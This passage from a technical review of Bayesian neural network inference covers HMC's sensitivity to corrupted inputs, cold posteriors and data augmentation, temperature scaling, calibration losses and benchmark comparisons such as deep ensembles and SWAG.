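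Dead pixels are one case of a general rule. If some weighted sum of the inputs is the same for every training image, for instance because two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data do not constrain the first-layer weights along that direction. With independent Gaussian priors on the first layer, the posterior along that direction then equals the prior. For convolutional networks, the same argument applies to the small patches that each filter covers, where pixels tend to be strongly related. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the prediction on MNIST. Along the directions in which the training images hardly vary, the HMC weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the weights from ordinary training were near zero. Noise along these directions harmed the HMC average but barely affected the single network. Noise along the directions of greatest variation affected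 the two about equally.

The rule also predicts that random noise should hurt HMC more than shifting, scaling or rotating an image, because noise breaks fixed relations between pixels and the other changes mostly preserve them. In their tests with small networks, HMC did best on shifts, rotations and similar changes and worst on noise. On MNIST images with added fog or brightness, HMC with a heavy-tailed prior fell to the level of random guessing, while an ensemble of ten convolutional networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When they applied the same convolutional networks to house numbers, HMC trailed both the ensemble and the single network by almost 20 points.

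Deep ensembles avoid the random signals that idle weights cause in HMC because each member is a single trained network in which weight decay has removed those weights. Without weight decay, idle weights would stay at their random starting values, and an ensemble would carry random signals much as HMC does. Monte Carlo dropout also modifies ordinary training and avoids these signals for the same reason.

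The ELBO suggests that mean-field VI partly avoids this problem. If a pixel is always black, the best Gaussian for its weight is still the prior, since any other choice adds to the KL penalty without improving the fit. But VI differs from the exact posterior when several pixels are related. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data fix the sum of the two weights to within 0.1. Under the exact posterior, each weight alone has a standard deviation of 0.71, because only the sum is known. The closest mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the correlation between the weights and gives each a standard deviation of 0.10. If corruption turns off one of the two pixels, the signal varies by 0.71 under the exact posterior and by only 0.10 under VI. VI is therefore more robust here because it cannot represent correlations, although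 this also makes it a worse approximation to the posterior.

This failure is a property of the posterior, so running the chains for longer would not fix it, but changing the prior helps. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights along a direction in which the data never vary then have a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on noise and on data from a different source. HMC still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the prior helped convolutional networks on MNIST little until it was combined with a constraint on the sum of the weights. Lowering the posterior temperature, which had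 restored robustness in an earlier MNIST test, made little difference on average.

### Test scores are a poor guide to closeness

Few users have the computing power for a reference run, so they may rely on test scores to judge whether a method has found the posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, tested whether good scores are evidence of this. They compared ten methods with HMC runs of 50,000 iterations on tasks small enough to plot: regression with one input and two-class problems with two inputs. All the regression networks had 50 hidden units, the same prior and the true noise level, so the methods differed only in how they approximated the posterior.

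In one regression task, the target was $0.1x^3$ plus noise, with no training inputs between −1 and 1. The network could represent many curves across that gap, so the HMC intervals widened there. But the true curve is almost flat in the gap, so a method was not penalized for overconfidence there. In a second task, the target was a wavier curve with only a few training points in the middle, which matched the model's uncertainty much better.

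| Method | RMSE, cubic | Log-likelihood, cubic | RMSE, wavy | Log-likelihood, wavy | Coverage of 95% intervals, wavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.18 | −0.42 | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% |
| SGHMC | 0.22 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% |
| SGLD | 0.16 | −0.28 | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | −0.33 | 1.45 | −5.99 | 60% |
| Mean-field VI | 0.26 | −0.45 | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% |

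On the cubic task, SGLD, dropout and the ensemble all beat HMC on log-likelihood, and every method's 95% intervals covered 100% of the test points. SGHMC came last, although Yao and colleagues judged its predictions the most similar to HMC's. On the wavy task, the methods closest to HMC mostly scored better. A good score indicated closeness to the posterior only when the model suited the data, and a user with real data cannot check whether it does.

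In the better-matched classification task, the most accurate method was a form of VI that allows correlated weights, at 86% against 83% for HMC, but its log-likelihood was much worse, at −2.36 against −0.34. The accuracy gap is three of the 100 test points and could be chance. Yao and colleagues also started several variational methods from the average of the HMC samples, to rule out a bad starting point, and the results hardly changed. Even a Gaussian with all the correlations of the HMC samples predicted quite differently from the samples, so no Gaussian could capture the posterior's shape, even for a network this small.

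Yao and colleagues' HMC reference also has a weakness, because its trajectory length started at 0.2 (100 leapfrog steps of 0.002), while the rule that Izmailov and colleagues later proposed would give 1.57 for this prior. The step size adapted during the run, and Yao and colleagues checked plots of the chains for convergence.

Test scores depend on both the quality of the model and the quality of the approximation, so the organisers of a NeurIPS 2021 competition scored entries by their closeness to HMC instead. They drew the reference samples with the method of Izmailov and colleagues. According to *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the organisers' page, the larger of two tracks used CIFAR-10, photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, a collection of small medical images, and regression data. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the competition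 received hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries used approximations that cover several modes of the posterior. This fits the CIFAR-10 result, in which an ensemble of 50 separate solutions came closer to HMC than a Gaussian around one solution did. Because the competition scored only closeness to HMC, its results do not show whether the closest entries were also the most accurate or the best calibrated.

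### Coverage when the truth is known

Simulated data allow a stricter test because the researchers know the true probabilities. In the simulation by Ries and colleagues, Markov chain sampling reached 91% coverage, deep ensembles fell far short, and the other methods were in between. One of these was the bootstrap, which trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the training data.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval width | ECE |
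|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain sampling | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mean-field VI | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Four of the five methods had the same ECE, though their coverage ranged from 48% to 91%. VI had the widest intervals and still missed the true probability 41% of the time, so its intervals must often have been in the wrong place. The ensemble's intervals were narrow because its members were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starts. Their spread reflects how much the result depends on the optimiser, but not how much it would change with another sample of data. The bootstrap adds that variation and needs no more computation than an ensemble.

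Ries and colleagues applied the same five methods to a simulated aerial scene in which a model had to find small hidden targets. Markov chain sampling classified 81% of the pixels with high confidence, the bootstrap 78%, dropout 74%, the ensemble 71% and VI 27%. These figures alone don't show which method was right, which is why the researchers built the simulation.

A companion study by Ries, Adams and colleagues, *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, varied the number of units per layer from 2 to 40. In a regression task with a block of inputs missing from the training data, networks fitted by Markov chain sampling were among the most accurate. With ten or more units, their 90% intervals had more than 90% coverage in the gap, but they became too wide to be useful. At 40 units the average interval there was 27.4 wide, while the noise alone would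 require 3.3. The deep ensemble and the bootstrap had far too little coverage. In the classification task, sampling kept its coverage near 90% as the networks grew, though its intervals again widened. Its ECE was similar to the ensemble's, and a bootstrap with five units per layer had the best ECE. Sampling represented the model's uncertainty faithfully, and that uncertainty grew with the model's flexibility.

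### Posterior or sampler?

Sheinkman and Wade found nearly the opposite. On their one-dimensional curve, HMC understated its uncertainty more than mean-field VI, although it had a lower error at every width they tried for networks with one hidden layer. When they trained on the middle of the input range and tested on the two ends, HMC with ReLU units had a lower error than VI except at the greatest width, but its coverage was close to zero. With ReLU units, extra layers helped VI but worsened HMC. The published version, *Understanding the Trade-Offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), concludes that VI gave better uncertainty estimates overall, and that combining several VI runs matched HMC's accuracy with much less computation.

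Their suspicion that the chains explored the posterior poorly is plausible, because each chain had 1,000 warm-up steps and between 1,000 and 4,000 samples, which is short for a posterior with many modes. Their check gives this explanation limited support. They ran HMC from ten random starts on a network of 20 units and combined the runs in three ways. None of the combinations improved error or coverage much over a single run. If the chains had been trapped in regions with different predictions, averaging them should have widened the intervals and covered more of the curve, although all ten chains could still have missed the same region.

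The model itself may also be at fault. It estimates the noise level from the data under a prior with a scale of 0.001, while the simulated noise has a scale of 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, the most probable noise level under this prior would be about 0.07, even if the network followed the true curve perfectly. The model would then treat every observation as more than three times as precise as it is. Intervals from the exact posterior would be too narrow by a similar factor, so HMC would give poor intervals even if it sampled the posterior accurately. VI has the same prior, but it fails to represent correlations, which can widen some intervals and may have partly offset this error.

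The noise prior explains the results at the ends of the range less well. Far from the data, the assumed noise matters little and an exact posterior should become less certain, as it did in the gap in the companion study by Ries and colleagues. Sheinkman and Wade's HMC intervals for a network of 200 units did not widen at the ends of the range, which suggests poor sampling or a weight prior too narrow for such a steeply oscillating curve. A rerun with a realistic noise prior would help separate the causes. If the intervals inside the data range then covered the curve at the stated rate, the original narrowness there came from the model. If they stayed too narrow, the sampler would be the likelier cause.

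## Experiments that change the temperature, the data augmentation or the training objective

Researchers can see a trade-off between accuracy and calibration only by changing one setting and keeping the rest of the experiment fixed. They have done this with the posterior temperature, data augmentation and the training loss.

"Temperature" has two meanings here. The posterior temperature changes the distribution over weights, and therefore which networks enter the average, so it can change the predicted classes. Temperature scaling adjusts the outputs of a trained model, which changes its probabilities but not its predicted classes.

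### Cold posteriors

The posterior at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\bigl(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

Tempering raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$ and renormalizes it. $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and $T<1$ gives a cold posterior. If one weight setting has 20 times the posterior density of another, the ratio at $T=0.1$ becomes $20^{10}$, about ten trillion, so samples concentrate around the highest-density settings. With a Gaussian prior, cooling has the same effect as copying the training set $1/T$ times and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. As $T$ approaches zero, only the peaks of the posterior remain, and sampling several of them approaches a deep ensemble. Sampling at temperature $T$ requires only a small change to the sampler. In SGLD, for example, the variance of the injected noise is multiplied by $T$.

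Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to cold posteriors in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a small-batch sampler and averaged 27 networks. At $T=1$ the average classified 88.2% of test images correctly, while an ordinarily trained single network reached 92.2%. Accuracy and NLL both improved markedly once $T$ fell below 1/10, and at $T=10^{-4}$ the average still beat the single network. A text classifier on IMDB did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved ECE and the Brier score on both datasets, so these experiments show no trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

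This result was a problem for Bayesian methods. The exact posterior average gives the best possible prediction when the model is right, so the sampler, the prior or the likelihood had to be at fault. Wenzel and colleagues found little evidence that the sampler was to blame. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, it agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$. They also estimated that an unlimited number of samples would lower the NLL at $T=1$ only from about 0.36 to 0.34, which was still worse than the cold posteriors. They suspected the prior, because a typical network drawn from it put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the advantage of cold posteriors.

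Many variational methods had been using cold posteriors already. Their users multiply the KL penalty in the ELBO by a weight $\lambda$ below 1 and maximise

$$\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

Some variational methods multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a weight $\lambda$. Dividing this objective by $\lambda$ does not move its maximum, and it gives an ordinary ELBO with the log-likelihood multiplied by $1/\lambda$. These methods therefore fit a posterior whose likelihood has temperature $\lambda$ and whose prior is unchanged. Wenzel and colleagues found published values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$. Noci, Roth and colleagues (*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, 2021) point out that, under a Gaussian prior, cooling only the likelihood is practically equivalent to cooling the whole posterior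 if one also searches over enough prior variances.

### Switching off augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. They ran the published code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without random flips and crops, using either batch normalization or the per-image normalization from their own HMC runs.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
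|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without it. Augmentation raised accuracy by only about one point at $T=1$, but by six to nine points at $T=0.1$. The dispute matters in practice because the best results in the table still come from a cold posterior with augmentation, and few users want to give augmentation up.

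Izmailov and colleagues also varied the temperature with HMC on IMDB, without data augmentation. They ran one chain of 40 samples at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, while colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. Because only the temperature changed, this is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but it is small, and one short chain per temperature is weak evidence for it. If the averaged prediction was underconfident on IMDB, as it was on CIFAR-10, colder posteriors probably improved ECE because their samples disagree less, which makes the average more confident. Temperature scaling could also make the $T=1$ average more confident, without reducing its accuracy.

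This leaves the IMDB result of Wenzel and colleagues unexplained, because they used no augmentation there either. The sampler is a plausible cause. With the same code and its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with 81% in the original paper. Sampling was also fragile for this network. When Wenzel and colleagues removed a step that rescales the updates layer by layer, accuracy at $T=1$ fell from 82% to 51%, about the level of guessing.

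### Why augmentation distorts the count of the data

Suppose augmentation turns each training image $x_i$ into $B$ altered versions $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iB}$. Training code picks a random version at each step but still scales the gradient to the number of original images. Over many steps, the likelihood it uses is

$$\prod_i\prod_{b=1}^{B}p(y_i\mid x_{ib},w)^{1/B}.$$

Each altered image therefore enters the likelihood at temperature $B$. This is harmless if the network gives all versions the same probability, because the $B$ factors then multiply to exactly one ordinary factor. But if the versions are as different as separate photographs, they should count as $B$ images rather than one, so the likelihood is too soft and the posterior underfits. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) link augmentation to cold posteriors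 through this softening, because cooling restores the weight that augmentation takes away.

The right count lies between the two extremes, since altered versions of one image carry some new information but are far from independent. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out a simple case. The task is to estimate the mean of some numbers that have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and augmentation makes $B$ copies of each number by adding fresh noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. A modeller who wrongly treats all copies as independent gets exactly the correct posterior at the temperature

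$$T^*=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2+B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With ten copies and equal variances, $T^*$ is 5.5. This is a hot posterior, whereas the neural network experiments favour cold ones. The two results are consistent because their temperatures are relative to different baselines. The formula starts from a posterior that counts every copy in full, while the usual training code counts the ten copies as one, which amounts to a temperature of 10. Relative to that code, a temperature of 5.5 is cooling by a factor of 0.55. In general the factor is $T^*/B$, which lies between $1/B$, for copies that differ greatly, and 1, for identical copies.

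If this account is right, a network should need less cooling when its architecture already treats altered versions of an input alike. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, which build symmetries such as rotation into the layers, and found that the best temperature varied with the degree of built-in invariance. Some of the cold posterior effect may remain even with a proper likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Nabarro and colleagues, who averaged the network's outputs over the altered versions before computing the likelihood. Their model still showed the effect with augmentation, but not without it.

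### Why the classification likelihood overstates label noise

In regression, a modeller who believes the measurements are precise can set a small noise variance so that the fitted curve passes close to the data. The softmax likelihood has no such setting, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that it assumes far too much uncertainty about the labels, because benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain almost no labelling errors.

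Their argument treats the list of class probabilities for one training image as the unknown. Start with a uniform distribution over all possible lists for $K$ classes, and then observe one label. Bayes' rule multiplies the uniform density by the probability of the labelled class. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard family for lists of probabilities, and under it the expected probability of the labelled class is $2/(K+1)$. That is 18% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred. A single label is weak evidence to a model that allows for arbitrary label noise. Cooling the likelihood raises the factor to the power $1/T$, and the expected probability becomes

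$$\frac{1+1/T}{K+1/T}.$$

With a uniform prior over class probabilities and one observed label, the expected probability of that label at $T=0.1$ is 55% for ten classes and 10% for a hundred. Kapoor and colleagues say this calculation is only a guide, because a Gaussian prior on the weights does not give a uniform prior over class probabilities.

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian priors of many scales. At every scale, the posterior at $T=1$ had low confidence on the training images, while some cold posteriors reached 99%. However, the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, drawn without augmentation, were often extremely confident on test images, so not every posterior for this network has low confidence at $T=1$.

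If cooling works by correcting the model's assumption about label noise, building the right assumption into the model should work as well. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the softmax likelihood with a noisy Dirichlet model that has a setting for label noise, and it matched or exceeded the cold posterior at $T=1$. Marek and colleagues found that this model is equivalent to a valid prior combined with an extra quadratic term in the likelihood, and that neither part alone did as well as cooling. To correct the prior alone, they considered a Dirichlet prior that favours confident predictions. Its density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero, and because weights can also grow without limit, the posterior has infinite total mass and cannot be sampled. They therefore capped the density, and the capped prior nearly matched the cold posterior. It can be unstable because its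 pull sometimes overwhelms that of the data, but starting from a trained network helps.

### Other causes of the effect

Data augmentation alone can produce the cold posterior effect, but Noci and colleagues showed that the effect can also arise without it. They started with ResNet-20 on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN training sets without augmentation, where $T=1$ was close to optimal, and then produced the effect in three separate ways.

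Noci and colleagues examined several possible causes of the cold posterior effect, including data augmentation and data curation, which Aitchison had proposed in 2020. If a dataset keeps only images on which $S$ labellers agree, the likelihood of a label is $p(y\mid x,w)^S$, which is a cold likelihood with $T=1/S$. Noci and colleagues simulated the labellers with a trained network and dropped the images on which they disagreed. The effect appeared only when they filtered the test images in the same way. They did not find it on the two real datasets, both of which humans had curated. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also describes curation as only a partial explanation.

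Cooling also helped more when Noci and colleagues trained on less data, using random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images. The log-likelihood has one term per image while the log prior enters once, so the prior matters most when there is little data. Noci and colleagues concluded that the usual Gaussian prior is poor. They measured the effect by NLL, so accuracy and calibration may not have improved equally. Kapoor and colleagues examined a reported effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and found that cooling raised accuracy by about 0.25 points but generally did not improve calibration.

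Cold posteriors can also predict better when there is no sampling error. Noci and colleagues cite work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian processes, whose regression posterior has an exact formula and so needs no sampling. Cooling still helped there when the model overestimated the noise. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proposes underfitting as the common explanation for these cases, because a cold posterior can predict better only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Soft augmented likelihoods, excessive label noise and a dominant prior all cause underfitting.

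In *Position*, a paper that argues for wider use of sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the cold posterior effect to interactions with augmentation and to the classification likelihood, and they see no flaw in the posterior as a target. This explanation fits the experiments on full image datasets reasonably well. It fits the small-data results of Noci and colleagues less well, which matters for scientific applications because they often have little data.

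The underfitting account also explains when cooling should improve both accuracy and calibration. A posterior that underfits is underconfident and makes avoidable mistakes, so cooling improves both, as Wenzel and colleagues found. Once the posterior fits well, further cooling removes useful disagreement between networks, and accuracy falls. Calibration may still improve for a while if the averaged prediction was underconfident, which would explain the small trade-off on IMDB.

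### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $s$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/s}}.$$

Dividing the logits by $s$ lowers the confidence when $s$ is above 1 and raises it when $s$ is below 1. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At $s=2$ they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Because $s$ is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Users choose the $s$ that minimises NLL on held-out data. A single parameter is unlikely to overfit, but it cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

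In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, temperature scaling cut the ECE of single networks by almost four fifths. But when Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on the same dataset, scaling raised the ECE from 0.060 to 0.080, with accuracy at 73.9% in both cases. This can happen because $s$ is fitted to minimise NLL, which need not minimise a binned ECE, and because it is fitted on held-out images, which may differ by chance from the test images. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, they report 47.6% accuracy without scaling and 45.4% with it. Scaling cannot change accuracy, so the two results must come from different trained networks, and their ECEs (0.217 and 0.283) do not isolate the effect of scaling.

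### Scaling before or after averaging

A user can apply temperature scaling to an ensemble by scaling each member's logits and then averaging the probabilities, or by averaging the probabilities first and scaling the result. Scaling the average with temperature $s$ raises each averaged probability to the power $1/s$ and renormalises. This keeps the order of the classes, so accuracy cannot change.

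Scaling the members before averaging can change the ensemble's prediction, even though it changes no member's prediction. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.999, 0.20 and 0.20 in a two-class problem. The average is 0.47, so the ensemble predicts the other class. With $s=2$ the probabilities become 0.97, 0.33 and 0.33, and their average is 0.55, so the ensemble predicts "cat". The first network's probability barely changes, while the other two move towards one half and pull the average down less. Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble had the same accuracy with or without scaled members.

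The effect on calibration was much larger. Scaling the members more than doubled that ensemble's ECE because their average became underconfident. Scaling the average afterwards can correct this, as in the earlier example of three networks with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes. The table compares members that always have a confidence of 0.99 with members whose confidence was first lowered to 0.80 by temperature scaling. In both cases, the last step fits one $s$ to the average by minimising NLL.

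| | Members at 0.99 | Members at 0.80 after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the average | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| ECE after scaling the average | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.094 | 0.122 |
| Brier score after scaling the average | 0.089 | 0.085 |

The ensemble's accuracy is the same in every cell. When the members have a confidence of 0.99, the average has a confidence of 0.99 on unanimous answers, which is about right. On split answers its confidence is 0.66, which is too low because the majority is right 80% of the time. A single temperature cannot raise the second confidence without also raising the first. When the members have a confidence of 0.80, both confidences of the average are too low by a similar factor in the logits, so a single temperature corrects both. In this example, scaling the members and then the average is the best of the four procedures, and scaling only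 the members is the worst. Real networks make correlated mistakes, which makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence, so scaling the members first may help less. The final temperature should still be fitted to the average, since that is the prediction a user receives.

The same scaling step applies to samples from HMC, VI or dropout. If $s$ is fitted for one method but not another, the difference in their results reflects the scaling as well as the methods.

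### The accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss

Instead of correcting a finished model, a researcher can add a calibration term to the training loss. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, did this for mean-field VI. Their starting point is that a good model should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, $u=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. A threshold on $u$ separates certain from uncertain predictions and sorts each batch into four groups:

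| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $n_{AC}$ | $n_{AU}$ |
| Wrong | $n_{IC}$ | $n_{IU}$ |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score is the share of predictions in the two desirable groups, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AvUC}}=-\log\frac{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}{n_{AC}+n_{AU}+n_{IC}+n_{IU}}.$$

If a batch of 100 predictions has 70 right and certain, 15 wrong and uncertain, 10 right and uncertain and 5 wrong and certain, the score is 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. Training minimises the negative ELBO plus $\beta$ times this loss, except in the first few epochs, which use the ELBO alone. The threshold between certain and uncertain is the midpoint between the average uncertainty of right predictions and that of wrong predictions in those first epochs.

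Gradient descent cannot use whole-number counts, so Krishnan and Tickoo replace each count with a sum of smooth terms. With $p$ for the confidence, a correct and certain prediction contributes $p\,(1-\tanh u)$, and a wrong and certain one contributes $(1-p)(1-\tanh u)$. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer at confidence 0.80 therefore adds 0.11 to the undesirable total, while one at 0.95 adds only 0.04. The added loss is weakest on the most confident mistakes, although the log-likelihood in the ELBO still penalises those heavily.

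The score also differs from calibration. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.6 on every answer it gets right and 0.5 on every answer it gets wrong. If the threshold lies between the two entropies, the model scores a perfect 1, yet it is badly underconfident at 0.6, where all its answers are right. The score mainly rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to refinement than to calibration.

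In Krishnan and Tickoo's experiments on large image datasets under distribution shift, VI with the added loss was better calibrated than the existing methods they compared it with. They also used the loss instead of NLL to choose $s$ in temperature scaling. Ordinary VI differs from their method only by the added term, so comparing the two is a fair test of that term, although Krishnan and Tickoo designed the loss themselves.

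### Doing without calibration losses, and training for refinement first

Ray and Srivastava (2026) argue in *VOLTA* that extra calibration losses do little. Their simplified method uses a deep encoder, a learned reference point for each class, the ordinary log loss and temperature scaling at the end. On CIFAR-10 it reached up to 86.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.010, while the ECEs of ten other methods ranged from 0.044 to 0.102. The ten included Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and temperature scaling alone, but no deep ensemble.

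Ray and Srivastava averaged over three random seeds, and the deep encoder and the fitted temperature appeared important when they tested the parts separately. Their comparison with the ten methods changes the encoder, the classifier and the scaling together, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show that any calibration loss is useless. Their method's accuracy is also modest, below the 92.2% of the ordinary ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained.

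Hebbalaguppe and colleagues test this more directly by training the same 50-layer network with ten different recipes. Their own method, RefCal, has two stages. The first, aimed at refinement, trains the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The second freezes that part of the network and trains only the final classifier, with the ordinary loss or a calibration loss. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for six of the recipes, alone and with the refinement stage.

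| Training objective | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, refinement first | ECE, refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 73.9% | 0.060 | 76.1% | 0.052 |
| Label smoothing | 74.7% | 0.110 | 75.8% | 0.092 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 75.9% | 0.048 | 75.9% | 0.085 |
| MMCE, a differentiable calibration penalty | 72.7% | 0.087 | 75.0% | 0.084 |
| AdaFocal, which gives easy examples less weight | 68.5% | 0.160 | 76.2% | 0.054 |
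| Mixup | 78.3% | 0.055 | 74.8% | 0.270 |

The first two columns partly support Ray and Srivastava. MMCE and AdaFocal were worse than the plain log loss on both measures, although they are designed to improve calibration. Label smoothing showed a trade-off, with slightly higher accuracy but nearly double the ECE. Mixup and margin-based label smoothing, which penalises logits only when they are too far apart, improved both measures.

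The refinement stage improved both accuracy and ECE for eight of the ten recipes. It helped most for recipes that had done badly without it. With margin-based label smoothing it left accuracy unchanged and worsened calibration, and with mixup it worsened both.

On the version of CIFAR-100 with unequal classes, where the rarest class has a tenth as many images as the most common, the refinement stage raised accuracy for every recipe, by 3 to 13 points. ECE again fell in eight of the ten. With mixup, the stage raised accuracy from 52.9% to 56.4% but tripled the ECE, from 0.061 to 0.188, whereas on the other dataset the same change did harm with no offsetting gain. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues kept the models with the best accuracy, without considering calibration.

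## Independent benchmarks on standard datasets

Someone choosing a method needs results for many methods on the same data, preferably from researchers who developed none of them. In most such benchmarks, small deep ensembles are hard to beat on image classification accuracy. Calibration rankings vary more, depending on the test data, the use of temperature scaling and how each team implemented the methods.

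### The first large comparison under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary networks (with and without temperature scaling), Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and deep ensembles under distribution shift. The data were images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), newsgroup posts and advertising clicks. The researchers trained every model on clean data, then tested it on clean data as well as rotated digits, corrupted photographs, text from other sources and advertising records with scrambled fields.

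Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distribution shift grew, and good calibration on clean data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Variational inference was promising on the small image datasets but hard to get working on ImageNet and text. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out data, calibrated the networks well on clean test data but fell behind the ensembles as the shift increased.

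A network's accuracy drops faster than its confidence on corrupted images, so temperature scaling tuned on clean images leaves it overconfident. Ensemble members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which makes their averaged prediction less confident where overconfidence is the biggest problem.

### Comparing log-likelihoods after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works well on test data of the same kind as the training data. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argued that no comparison of log-likelihoods is fair without it, so they ranked methods by the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature. To avoid setting training data aside, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on each half, scored the other half, and averaged over five random splits.

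Temperature scaling changed the rankings. Before scaling, dropout, VI and a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its width taken from the curvature of the loss) looked better than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but scaling removed most of that advantage on three of the four architectures. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved up to first place on two architectures. The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy also rose, from at least 0.86 to above 0.95, so ranking the methods by log-likelihood at their best temperatures gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

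Ashukha and colleagues also criticise scores for detecting a model's own mistakes, which measure whether its uncertainty is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Each model makes different mistakes, so each has a different detection task. A model that makes many easily spotted errors and a few subtle ones can score better than a model that makes only the subtle ones.

### SWAG and the size of an equivalent ensemble

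One of the methods that Ashukha and colleagues tested, SWAG, needs only one training run. Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in 2019. After ordinary training, the user continues with a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around a valley of the loss, and saves a snapshot at regular intervals. The average of the snapshots, $\bar w$, becomes the centre of a Gaussian, and their spread determines its shape. A sample is

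$$w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma\odot z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D\,z_2 .$$

$\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each weight over the snapshots, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian draws. The $K$ columns of $D$ are the deviations of the last $K$ snapshots from the average. If two weights rose and fell together during training, $D$ makes them do so in the samples, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot do. A simpler version, SWAG-diagonal, leaves out $D$, and both versions describe only one valley of the loss.

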